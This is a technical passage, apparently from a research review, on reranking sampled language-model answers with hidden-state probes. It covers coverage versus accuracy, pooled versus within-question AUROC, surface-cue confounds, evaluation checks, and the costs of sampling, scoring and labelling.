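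Accuracy usually stops rising before coverage does. For Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, doubling the pool from 16 to 32 samples raised coverage from 86.0% to 87.9%, while the probe's accuracy stayed at 77.8%. The gap between the probe and a perfect selector grew from 2.4 points with two samples to 10.1 with 32. *Large Language Monkeys* reports the same pattern in mathematics, where coverage eventually passed 95% but all the tested selection methods leveled off before 100 samples.

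Sampling more answers doesn't help a vote select a rare correct answer, because that answer never becomes the most common one. A probe could in principle pick it out, but each extra sample can also add a wrong answer that the probe scores higher.

### A formula for the effect of more samples

Gekhman and colleagues give a formula that includes both effects. It uses p, the chance that a sample is correct, and K, which they read here as the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one. With n samples, the chance that the top-scoring answer is correct is

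P(success) = the sum over i from 0 to n of C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n−i) × [1 − (1 − K^(n−i))^i]

The part before the square brackets is the chance that exactly i of the n samples are correct, which leaves n − i wrong ones. If each comparison is independent, a given correct answer beats all the wrong ones with probability K^(n−i). The chance that none of the i correct answers does so is (1 − K^(n−i))^i, so the bracket is the chance that at least one does.

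Suppose that one sample in ten is correct and the probe orders nine pairs in ten correctly, so p = 0.1 and K = 0.9. The formula then gives these results:

| Samples | Coverage | Chance of success | Pick rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| 5 | 41% | 29% | 71% |
| 10 | 65% | 34% | 53% |
| 30 | 96% | 17% | 18% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 0.09% | 0.09% |

Success peaks at ten samples and then falls sharply. With a hundred samples, about ninety are wrong, and the chance that a given correct answer outscores all of them is 0.9^90, or less than 1 in 10,000. Having about ten correct answers in the pool barely improves the odds of picking one.

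The formula's prediction is far from what happens in practice. With 1,000 samples, the probes of Gekhman and colleagues still picked a correct answer on only about half the covered questions, and the Qwen probe's accuracy on TriviaQA was flat between 16 and 32 samples. The formula fails because it treats every comparison as independent.

Sampled answers repeat. On the bus question, roughly three-quarters of the samples were "BMW", all with the same score, so if "Volvo" outscores one copy of "BMW", it outscores them all. Suppose a correct answer has a 90% chance of outscoring any given wrong answer. If ninety wrong samples contain only five different answers, the chance that the correct answer outscores them all is closer to 0.9^5, or 59%, than to 0.9^90.

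The comparisons are also correlated, because they all involve the same correct answer, and its score affects its chances against every rival. An average K of 0.9 could arise if the probe ranks the correct answer first on 90% of questions and last on the other 10%. The probe would then succeed 90% of the time, however many wrong answers the pool held. The same average could arise if exactly one wrong answer in ten outscores the correct one on every question. The probe would then fail whenever the pool included one of those higher-scoring wrong answers.

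For short answers, the gain from reranking should therefore level off rather than collapse as more answers are sampled. Once the pool contains every answer that the model gives with any regularity, further samples are mostly repeats and rarely change the choice. In reasoning models, copies of the same answer can score differently, so more samples give both wrong and correct answers more chances at an unusually high score.

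A larger K also doesn't always improve the top-ranked answer, as the earlier example with five ranked answers showed. Measuring accuracy on held-out questions is a safer way to choose K than using this formula.

Research on checkers that accept or reject each sample predicts that accuracy levels off, rather than collapsing, as more samples are drawn. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyzes a system that picks at random among the accepted samples. Suppose one sample in ten is correct, and the checker accepts 90% of correct samples and 5% of wrong ones. Then 9% of all samples are correct and accepted, and 4.5% are wrong but accepted, so the system's pick is right at most two-thirds of the time, however many samples it draws. With ten samples, the chance of success is about 51%.

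*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* makes the same argument about programs that must pass a set of tests. Resampling can't reduce the rate at which the tests accept wrong programs, so no amount of computation can raise accuracy above the ceiling. The argument doesn't apply exactly to picking the answer with the highest probe score, because this method has no fixed threshold for acceptance. But accuracy is similarly limited when a wrong answer reliably scores higher than the correct one, because more samples don't change that order.

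### Temperature

Raising the sampling temperature can also bring rare correct answers into the pool. In the Welsh example, if the choice depended on a single token with only two options, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would cut the odds against Blaenavon from 29:1 to about 5.4:1. The chance of finding it among thirty samples would rise from 64% to 99%. At temperature 0.5, that chance would be 3.5%.

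Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens, and a higher temperature raises the probability of many wrong names along with the right one. The pool then contains a correct answer for more questions, but it also contains more wrong answers that the probe has to score below the correct one.

An experiment on a different task shows how greater variety can backfire. *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026) had language models predict a particular person's stance on an issue. One method prompted the model to list several possible stances with a probability for each, and took the most probable. Gemini Flash, a Google model, included the person's actual stance in its list 73.2% of the time, but gave it the highest probability in only 34.8% of those cases. That is not much better than choosing at random among the nearly four stances on a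 typical list.

Multiplying the two gives an accuracy of about 25%. On all three models tested, this method covered the correct stance more than twice as often as asking for a single prediction, but it was less accurate. It selected answers using the model's own stated probabilities, so the result doesn't show how well a probe would have done. It does show why coverage alone is a poor basis for setting the temperature. A better choice is the temperature at which the probe's choices are most accurate on held-out questions, and that comparison should include a vote over the same samples.

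## Checking that the probe separates answers and not questions

A probe can earn a high pooled AUROC by recognizing which questions the model finds easy, and so detect errors well while choosing badly.

Here is a made-up case with two questions and ten samples for each:

| | Correct samples | Wrong samples |
|---|---|---|
| Question A (easy) | 9, each scored 0.90 | 1, scored 0.95 |
| Question B (hard) | 1, scored 0.05 | 9, each scored 0.10 |

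The twenty samples form 100 correct-incorrect pairs. The nine correct answers to question A all score higher than the nine wrong answers to question B, so 81 pairs are in the right order. The other 19 are in the wrong order because the wrong answer to A has the highest score of all and the correct answer to B has the lowest. The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.81, just below what Orgad and colleagues measured for their best probes on TriviaQA.

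Within-question AUROC counts only the 18 pairs whose two answers belong to the same question. In all 18, the probe scores the wrong answer higher, so the AUROC is 0 and the probe picks a wrong answer for both questions. A majority vote would get question A right if its nine correct answers agree, and a random pick would be right half the time on average. The probe is still useful for detecting errors, because rejecting every answer that scores below 0.5 would leave ten answers, nine of them correct.

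A probe can also have a low pooled AUROC and still choose correctly within each question. Suppose it scored the correct answers to A at 0.10 and the wrong one at 0.05, and scored the correct answer to B at 0.95 and the wrong ones at 0.90. It would choose a correct answer to both questions, but its pooled AUROC would be 0.19.

The mismatch matters more on real datasets, which have many more questions. In a test with 500 questions of each kind, fewer than 0.04% of the correct-incorrect pairs would come from the same question. Pooled AUROC would then depend almost entirely on comparisons between answers to different questions, which a selector never makes.

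Within-question AUROC for a single question is the same as the pair-ranking score K, except that AUROC counts a tie as half a success and K counts it as a failure. When they define K, Gekhman and colleagues stress that AUROC usually covers a whole dataset, and that a scoring method can perform very differently within questions and across them.

### Within-question results for reasoning models

Xi and colleagues calculated both kinds of AUROC for their probes on Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. They took ten samples per question and kept the questions with both correct and incorrect samples. They also used these questions to test two other scores, answer frequency (the number of samples that give the same answer) and the confidence that the model writes next to its answer.

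| Model and benchmark | Mixed questions | Probe, pooled | Probe, within | Frequency, within | Written confidence, within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | 266 | 0.948 | 0.743 | 0.706 | 0.639 |
| Qwen3-14B, EntityQuestions | 234 | 0.913 | 0.700 | 0.683 | 0.601 |
| Qwen3-14B, NQ-open | 361 | 0.826 | 0.587 | 0.610 | 0.558 |
| Qwen3-14B, SimpleQA-Verified | 158 | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.512 | 0.576 |
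| Qwen3-14B, all four | 1,019 | | 0.650 | 0.637 | 0.596 |
| Ministral-3-8B, TriviaQA | 302 | 0.919 | 0.723 | 0.773 | 0.585 |
| Ministral-3-8B, EntityQuestions | 175 | 0.902 | 0.672 | 0.704 | 0.568 |
| Ministral-3-8B, NQ-open | 362 | 0.816 | 0.587 | 0.630 | 0.521 |
| Ministral-3-8B, SimpleQA-Verified | 173 | 0.628 | 0.555 | 0.533 | 0.487 |
| Ministral-3-8B, all four | 1,012 | | 0.637 | 0.669 | 0.544 |

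The probe's within-question figure is 0.07 to 0.24 below its pooled figure on every dataset. The lower ends of its confidence intervals are still above 0.5 everywhere, so the probe does detect something about individual answers. But counting identical answers works about as well. Xi and colleagues describe the probe as no better than answer frequency. It is slightly better than frequency for Qwen and slightly worse for Ministral, and each score does better in four of the eight comparisons.

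These figures match the selection results better than pooled AUROC does. In five of the eight cases, the score with the higher within-question AUROC also chose more accurately from 32 samples. In the other three, the probe and the vote were within 0.6 percentage points of each other. The probe's largest loss to the vote was with Qwen on NQ-open, even though its pooled AUROC there was 0.826.

The table also shows that only 158 to 362 of the 1,000 questions in each benchmark had both correct and incorrect answers among the ten samples. The other questions don't test selection, because every selector gets the same result on them.

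A training experiment in the same paper gives more evidence that the probe's signal is mostly about the question. Xi and colleagues fine-tuned models to state the probe's score as their confidence. In one version, the target for each training answer was its own score. In another, the target was the average score of 20 answers to the same question, which removes the differences between those answers' scores.

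The version trained on averages was better calibrated on the three benchmarks other than TriviaQA. The typical gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.113 to 0.099 for Qwen, and from 0.140 to 0.089 for Ministral. Pooled AUROC did not fall for either model. Training on the differences between answers to the same question was therefore unnecessary for estimating confidence. The evidence is weaker for Qwen, because the answers kept for its training already had scores close to their question's average.

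All of these results come from a probe that reads the last token before the answer. A probe on the answer tokens could compare the actual name with the question, which might help it rank answers.

Xi and colleagues tried such positions, including the first and last tokens of the answer and an average over all its tokens. But their within-question analysis uses only the token before the answer. That position scored close to the best overall, but it may not do as well at ranking answers to the same question. They also replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, which was not consistently better on calibration and pooled AUROC. Because neither comparison measured ranking within a question, another position or a neural network probe could still be better at selecting answers.

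### A test with half the answers wrong

Another way to stop a probe from relying on easy questions is to test it only where the model is right about half the time. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) does this with two older models, Llama 2 7B and OPT-6.7B.

The first experiment reproduced an earlier one in which a small neural network classified statements as true or false from the hidden state at the end of each statement. The statements followed templates. For example, one true statement was "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 1", and its false version gave the number as 34. On topics left out of its training, the network averaged 83% accuracy at the best layer of Llama 2.

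They then built a harder test from each model's own answers:

1. Ask the model each TriviaQA question ten times, with examples that lead it to reply in a full sentence.
2. Have GPT-4o mini, a model from OpenAI, grade the replies against the gold answer.
3. Keep only the questions that the model answered correctly about half the time.
4. Train the network on questions from 13 of the 14 quiz websites in the dataset, and test it on the remaining one.

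This left about 5,000 sentences per model. For one question, Llama 2's replies included "Arthur was married to Guinevere" and "Lancelot was married to Guinevere". Across layers, average accuracy ranged from 56% to 59% for Llama 2 and from 56% to 58% for OPT, compared with about 50% for guessing. Adjusting the threshold between true and false made no notable difference.

The fall from 83% does not measure how much the network had relied on question difficulty. The template statements were also about half true, and their false versions were often implausible. The harder test replaced these false versions with errors the model actually makes, which are closer to the wrong answers in a candidate pool.

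The experiment measured whether each sentence fell on the correct side of a single threshold used for all questions. Xi and colleagues cite this work as evidence about picking the correct sample, but the experiment did not involve picking, and a selector does not need a shared threshold.

On Qwen3-32B, Gekhman and colleagues' probe had a threshold accuracy of 64.0%, not far above Servedio and colleagues' figures, but it still ranked answers to the same question better than any rival score. The two studies are therefore compatible. The low accuracies are a reason to expect modest gains from a probe, but they do not show how well it would select among answers to the same question.

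### What question difficulty cannot explain

Gekhman and colleagues have a good reply to the criticism of pooled AUROC, because they both trained their probe and measured its ranking on right and wrong answers to the same question.

A score that depends only on the question, such as its difficulty, is the same for every candidate answer, so selecting by it is no more accurate than picking at random. This argument also covers the probes of Orgad and colleagues. The probe of Gekhman and colleagues beat a random pick by about ten percentage points, so it must detect some difference between answers to the same question.

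When the probe chooses better than chance, it could be detecting correctness, likelihood, length or wording, and a high K does not distinguish between them.

### Surface cues

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, first posted in July 2026, has the clearest example of a selector that did well for the wrong reason. The task is artificial logic rather than factual question answering. Each prompt gives facts and rules, and the model must work out whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The 2.6-billion-parameter model is "looped", meaning it runs the same layers several times for each token.

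On the first 39 mixed pools, a selector with no access to hidden states did about as well as the probe, choosing a correct answer in 35 pools to the probe's 34. It used each answer's length, a length ratio, whether the answer had a final-answer line and whether it had reached the token limit.

Samples with no readable answer, which counted as incorrect, explain this result. At least one appeared in 34 of the 39 pools. In 26 of those 34 pools, every readable answer was correct, so avoiding the unreadable ones guaranteed a correct choice.

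On the 32 mixed pools in which all four answers were readable, the probe picked a correct answer 27 times and the other selector 24 times, with 20.7 expected from a random pick. The probe's lead is too small to distinguish from zero. Even if the probe had been right on every question where the two selectors differed, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.25. By a rough calculation from the published confidence interval, the interval for a lead of this size would exclude zero only with almost 90 mixed pools, or about 300 questions at the same rate of mixed pools.

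Another experiment in the study used only the first 48 tokens of each answer and left out answers that had already stated a conclusion. Across questions, the probe predicted eventual correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token probabilities. In a second test on 1,164 new questions, the author added simple features of the question, such as its length and the number of reasoning steps required, to the token-probability baseline. This baseline reached 0.681, about the same as the probe's 0.683. Adding the hidden states to the baseline raised its AUROC by 0.053, but the confidence interval included zero.

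When comparing two answers to the same question, the probe still scored the correct one higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs. However, a simple classifier using word counts from the same 48 tokens reached 75%, so the probe had no advantage over the visible text.

Both seem to have picked up on how soon the model would answer. In 78% of the pairs in the second test, the wrong answer came earlier in the text than the correct one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the remaining pairs, which is close to chance. The author ran this check after seeing the main results, and there were only 52 remaining pairs.

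A probe scoring a bare name such as "Blaenavon" cannot use unfinished reasoning or timing as a cue. It could still use other cues, such as the full official form of a company's name, and a pool may contain refusals like "None". Gekhman and colleagues found that classifiers trained on the text of questions and answers did no better than chance, which is evidence against such cues. The evidence is partial because they tested the classifiers on balanced pairs and did not use them to choose from whole candidate pools.

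Reasoning models offer more cues because they write at length before answering. Xi and colleagues trained a classifier on four surface features: the length of the response, its stated confidence, the number of hesitations and the probability of the answer tokens. Its pooled AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.858 for Qwen and 0.770 for Ministral, against 0.948 and 0.919 for the probe. The hidden states clearly add information beyond these features for detecting errors. But because the figures are pooled, they do not show whether the probe would choose better answers than the classifier would.

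### Checks to run on a reported gain

Six checks cover the main ways a gain can be misleading. All of them use the score and grade of every sample, so it is worth saving both during the experiment.

1. Calculate within-question AUROC on mixed pools, report how many there are, and do the same for likelihood, answer frequency and P(True). Average the result over questions, because adding up pairs gives a pool split five to five 25 pairs and a pool split nine to one only 9. For short answers, repeat the calculation with each distinct answer counted once, or hundreds of copies of "BMW" will count as hundreds of comparisons. The wrong answers should be the model's own. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, probes that ranked ready-made candidates well had AUROCs of only 0.35 to 0.48 on the model's own samples, although that test had just 16 questions.

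2. Train a selector on the text alone, using the same labeled answers as the probe. Its features should include length, format, refusals and any failure to extract an answer. It should be a simple classifier, because a large language model might know which Welsh town is correct, and its success would not show that the probe uses surface cues. To test whether hidden states add to these features, combine the two with care. The author of the looped-model study at first compressed 24,576 hidden-state values together with a handful of surface features, which left the surface features with almost no weight.

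3. Compare the probe with choosing the most likely sample. For a stricter test, use only the pairs in which the wrong answer is more likely than the correct one, as "BMW" was on the bus question. A probe that mostly tracks likelihood should rank fewer than half of these pairs correctly.

4. Split the data by question, so that samples from one question never appear in both training and test sets, and then by entity, so that the two sets share no subjects or answers. The looped-model author reports that an earlier paper on the same model had inflated results because related examples fell on both sides of a random split.

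5. Test the probe's lead over its best rival, not over greedy decoding, and use a paired test such as McNemar's. If the analysis uses resampling instead, it should resample questions, because answers to the same question are not independent. Small leads need large test sets. Suppose two selectors differ in correctness on 10% of 1,000 questions, and the probe wins 55 of these and loses 45. That is a lead of one percentage point, with a p-value of about 0.37. A one-point lead with the same rate of disagreement would need roughly 4,000 questions to approach significance at the 5% level.

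6. Have people check the grader, especially on mixed pools and on questions where the probe and its rival differ. Xi and colleagues checked 200 graded answers by reviewing 34 that string matching had flagged and ten that it had not. They found one grading error, in which the grader had treated two South African stadiums as the same place. In a second audit, of 500 TriviaQA answers, they reviewed the 214 that did not exactly match an accepted answer and confirmed 210 of the grades. Correcting the clear errors barely changed the probe's pooled AUROC. Within-question results are more fragile. With ten samples per question, an error rate of 0.5% per answer could put a misgraded answer in up to 50 of 1,000 pools, and most of these would be uniform pools that now look mixed. Qwen had only 266 mixed pools on TriviaQA. Xi and colleagues also warn that the grader and the probe may fail on the same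 obscure names, in which case their errors would not average out.

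## What sampling, scoring and labelling cost

A gain that passes these checks still has to be worth the extra computation and labelling. Reranking adds computation to every question, mostly to sample the answers and sometimes to score them. Someone also has to collect graded answers beforehand to train the probe.

### Sampling

Thirty samples need not cost thirty times as much as one greedy answer. Serving software can process the prompt once and reuse the result, so only the cost of the answers multiplies. Suppose the prompt has 50 tokens and the answer 5. This table counts the tokens processed, first for a model that answers directly and then for one that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning first. The brackets compare each total with the cost of one answer:

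| | One answer | 30 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 55 | 200 (3.6×) | 5,050 (92×) |
| Reasoning, then answer | 1,055 | 30,200 (29×) | 1,005,050 (953×) |

Thirty samples with reasoning take about six times as many tokens as a thousand short ones.

Token counts roughly measure computation but predict waiting time poorly. A model processes the tokens of a prompt in parallel but generates an answer one token at a time. A graphics processor (GPU) with enough memory can generate many samples at once, so thirty samples usually take much less than thirty times as long as one.

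For short answers, a program could save more computation, because samples that begin with the same tokens can share the work for those tokens. All 1,000 first tokens come from one probability distribution, which the model computes once. On the bus question, about 761 samples would be "BMW", and the program would need to process that answer only once. Sharing would save little when the samples include reasoning, because long texts soon diverge.

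### Scoring

A linear probe for Llama 3.1 8B multiplies each of 4,096 activations by its own weight. The model itself performs roughly eight billion multiplications per token, so the probe adds almost no computation. Storing one hidden state takes about 8 kilobytes at two bytes per number, or 8 megabytes for 1,000 samples.

This assumes that the software keeps the hidden states during generation. Piotrowski and colleagues warn that extracting them can slow generation considerably. The alternative is to run the finished answers through the model again. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Getting the Parameters Right*, count one forward pass, a single run over existing text, for each candidate they score. Short answers need only one pass per distinct answer. Samples with reasoning are nearly all different, so each needs its own pass, although processing existing text is faster than generating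 it.

Free-form replies can add another model run each, to extract the exact answer.

P(True) always needs an extra pass per distinct answer, with a longer prompt. If the judging prompts share a 100-token opening that is processed once, and each adds 30 tokens for the answer and the instructions after it, judging ten distinct answers would take 400 tokens, twice as many as drawing thirty short samples.

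A majority vote needs no further pass, but it has to merge different wordings of the same answer. Ignoring capitals and punctuation takes almost no compute. The clustering procedure of Cao and colleagues instead uses a language inference model to compare pairs of answers in both directions. If ten answers all have different meanings, that takes 45 comparisons, or 90 runs of the inference model.

For thirty short samples with ten distinct answers, the selectors compare as follows:

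| Selector | Extra model runs per question | Needs graded training answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood, token probabilities kept | 0 | no |
| Majority vote, simple text matching | 0 | no |
| Majority vote, merging by meaning | up to 90, inference model | no |
| P(True) | 10 | no |
| Probe, hidden states kept | 0 | yes |
| Probe, hidden states not kept | 10 | yes |

Published timings come from reasoning and coding tasks, where the usual alternative is a reward model, a separate language model trained to grade answers. Shyamal and colleagues timed their scorer, a neural network with a few million parameters, at 0.15 to 0.3 milliseconds, and a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters at 25 to 189 milliseconds. Their scorer also chose answers more accurately in 11 of 14 combinations of model and test set, although several of its leads were smaller than the variation between runs.

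Piotrowski and colleagues used decision trees to score Llama 3.1 8B's solutions to 1,319 school-level math problems. Once the hidden states were available, scoring took about 3.4 seconds on a laptop's processor. A reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B took nearly 20 minutes on a data-center GPU, about 350 times as long.

These ratios leave out the computation needed to generate the solutions. Piotrowski and colleagues acknowledge that, with generation included, their method is at most twice as fast when the reward model is about the size of the generator. The speedup is smaller with a smaller reward model. One with 1.5 billion parameters needs about a fifth as much computation per token as OLMo-2-7B, one of the generators that Shyamal and colleagues tested, so removing it would cut total computation by only about 18%. A probe also avoids the need to keep a second large model in GPU memory.

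### Labeling the training answers

Most factual datasets supply gold answers, so the work is in sampling and grading answers. The knowledge-aware recipe of Gekhman and colleagues draws 200 samples per training question. For 2,000 questions, that is up to 400,000 samples, as many as their selection method uses on 400 new questions. The recipe also keeps only questions that the model answers correctly with greedy decoding. If the model answered a fifth of questions correctly, a training set of 2,000 would require about 10,000 candidate questions.

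The grader is another language model that has to run once for each distinct answer that does not exactly match the gold answer, and people then have to check a sample of its grades. In their audits of 700 grades, Xi and colleagues reviewed 258 answers individually, which would take a little over four hours at a minute each.

Reasoning and coding tasks can need less data. Shyamal and colleagues trained one scorer on 164 programming problems, each with 16 solutions graded by running tests. Accuracy fell gradually as they used fewer problems. Training took 0.5 to 6.5 minutes, compared with 6 to 206 minutes for fine-tuning the language model itself as a judge.

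Piotrowski and colleagues' method used 5,000 graded solutions per dataset and trained in 15 minutes without a GPU. The reward models they compared it with had more than 250,000 training examples. The better reward model had a higher pooled AUROC than their method on three of five datasets and a lower one on the other two.

Labels take much more work to produce where no gold answers exist. Yu and colleagues studied tool calls, in which a model fills in the parameters of a structured request it sends to other software. User requests accumulate in logs with almost no effort, but an expert has to write and check each correct call field by field. On three of their seven datasets, they worked with only 150 labeled calls.

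A new model needs a new probe, but a small update to the same model may not require one. Yu and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.986 on its own data and 0.982 at the model's next training checkpoint, but only 0.770 on a different dataset. Transfer between kinds of math problem is uneven. A classifier that Piotrowski and colleagues trained on school-level problems reached 0.84 on competition problems, compared with 0.88 for one trained on competition problems. The competition classifier reached only 0.53 on linear equations, barely better than chance.

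### Access to the hidden states

The method needs hidden states, which text-only interfaces don't provide. This limits it to people running open-weight models, whose parameters are available to download, and companies running their own closed models.

One workaround is to pass the text to a second, open model and probe that model instead. Piotrowski and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on math solutions written by Microsoft's smaller Phi-3.5-mini. Across five datasets, a classifier on Llama's hidden states had a pooled AUROC of 0.76 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 to 0.96 for a classifier on Phi's hidden states. This may work less well for facts, because the second model can check the steps of a calculation but may never have learned which company made a particular bus.

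Xi and colleagues fine-tuned models to output the probe's score as text, so these models also work through a text interface. But the fine-tuning requires access to the weights, and choosing answers by the scores they output worked no better than a plain vote.

### Sampling more only when the first answer scores low

A probe can also save samples by identifying questions that don't need them. In the "conditional majority voting" of Piotrowski and colleagues, the model gives one greedy answer and the probe scores it. If the score is above a threshold, the program returns that answer. Otherwise it draws n more samples and takes a vote. The average number of generations per question is

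1 + (share of first answers below the threshold) × n

If 30% of first answers score low and n is 30, the method averages 10 samples per question. On linear equations and school-level word problems, it was more accurate than ordinary voting with the same total samples, over a wide range of totals. The threshold and n have to be tuned on held-out questions.

This rule uses the probe to tell easy questions from hard ones, which the probe does better than it ranks answers to the same question. But the rule stops sampling too early when the model is confidently wrong. Xi and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B multiple-choice questions with the options in four orders. Where the model chose the same wrong answer every time, the probe's score was about 0.67, so a threshold of 0.6 would accept that answer. On the Welsh town question, the program would draw more samples only if Caerleon's score fell below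 the threshold, even though finding Blaenavon requires a larger pool.

A low score can also trigger a second attempt, so each question needs at most two generations. Piotrowski and colleagues told the model that its solution was wrong and asked for a new one. Retrying every question lowered accuracy by 15 to 30 percentage points, because the model replaced many correct solutions. Retrying only low-scoring solutions clearly improved accuracy on two of four datasets and slightly improved it on the others, when the best threshold was used for each dataset.

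### Keeping the greedy answer by default

A program can also keep the greedy answer unless the probe gives another answer a clearly higher score. This doesn't reduce the number of samples needed, but it can prevent a sampled answer with a slightly higher score from replacing a correct greedy one.

Yu and colleagues tested rules of this kind on calls to cloud-networking software. Their pool contained one greedy call and 12 sampled ones, and the probe estimated the chance that each parameter value was correct. For a fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, a rule that stayed close to the greedy call raised the share of fully correct calls from 35.8% to 44.4%, a gain of 25 correct calls out of 293.

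Much of that gain may not carry over to factual answers. The winning rule kept the greedy values and decided only which parameters to include, so it corrected calls by removing unnecessary ones. A factual answer that is only a name has no parameters to remove. The gain also varied with the random seed used in training, from 3.4 to 10.2 points for a smaller model on the same test.

For short answers, the simplest version of the rule would require the best sampled answer to score higher than the greedy one by a set margin. On the bus question, "Volvo" scored 0.080 and "BMW", almost certainly the greedy answer, scored 0.024. A margin of 0.1 would keep the wrong answer, "BMW", even though the probe scores imply that the odds of "Volvo" being correct are more than three times those of "BMW". A margin in odds therefore makes more sense than one in probability when all the scores are low. The rule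 would be most useful for models like base Mistral-7B, for which choosing by probe score lowered accuracy on questions that greedy decoding usually got right.

Yu and colleagues also used the probe to avoid extra sampling at inference by sampling once, during training. They let a model answer unlabeled requests, kept the calls that the probe scored highly, and fine-tuned the model on those and the labeled calls. Across five models and seven datasets, greedy calls were fully correct 59.6% of the time, compared with 51.6% after training on the labeled calls alone and 53.9% when they kept every generated call. This report cites no test of this method or conditional voting on short factual questions.

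### Cost per additional correct answer

Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers per question and gained 2.5 percentage points of accuracy over greedy decoding. That is 40,000 samples (1,000 / 0.025) for each additional correct answer. At 5 tokens per sample, this takes 200,000 tokens. If the model wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, it would take about 40 million.

The same division gives very different costs for other results:

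| Test | Extra samples per question | Gain in points | Samples per additional correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues, average of three models | 1,000 | 2.5 | 40,000 |
| Orgad and colleagues, Mistral-7B-Instruct, TriviaQA | 30 | 8 | 375 |
| Orgad and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TriviaQA | 30 | 4 | 750 |
| Xi and colleagues, Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | 10 | 4.3 | 233 |
| Xi and colleagues, Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | 32 | 4.9 | 653 |
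| Yu and colleagues, cloud-networking calls | 12 | 8.5 | 141 |
| Yu and colleagues, general tool calls (BFCL) | 48 | 1.6 | 3,000 |

The gains for Qwen3-14B are over a single sample, and the others are over greedy decoding. Because the questions and models differ, the table doesn't show that small pools are always more efficient. The two Qwen rows can be compared directly, and there, going from 10 to 32 samples per question added 0.6 points, so each additional correct answer took nearly 3,700 more samples. On general tool calls, a pool of 13 candidates gave no gain, and Yu and colleagues needed 49 to gain 1.6 points, or five more correct calls out of 318.

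These figures attribute all the sampling to the probe, but choosing the most likely of the 1,000 samples gains 1.1 points without one. For someone who is drawing the samples anyway, the probe adds a further 1.4 points and requires only the labeled data and very little computation.

The same computation could also be used to run a larger model. Based on the earlier token counts, generating 1,000 short samples from a model with 8 billion parameters takes about ten times as much computation as generating one greedy answer from a model with 70 billion. Generating 30 samples takes less than half as much computation as the larger model's answer.

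A smaller pool may give much of the 2.5-point gain, because coverage rises fastest over the first samples. If a pool of 100 samples gave only a fifth of the gain, each additional correct answer would require 20,000 samples, half as many as with the larger pool.

Xi and colleagues measured accuracy at several pool sizes, up to 32 samples, but only for reasoning models. Shyamal and colleagues' scorer kept improving on coding as they drew more samples, but its accuracy leveled off or fell on some math tasks. Piotrowski and colleagues tested up to 16 samples on math. With the larger pools, choosing the top-scoring solution did worse than a plain vote.

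For chat models that answer factual questions directly, the evidence is less direct. Orgad and colleagues obtained their gains with thirty samples, but on easier questions than those behind the 2.5-point figure. Researchers could measure the effect of pool size on the harder questions by using random subsets of the 1,000 samples already drawn, without generating more.
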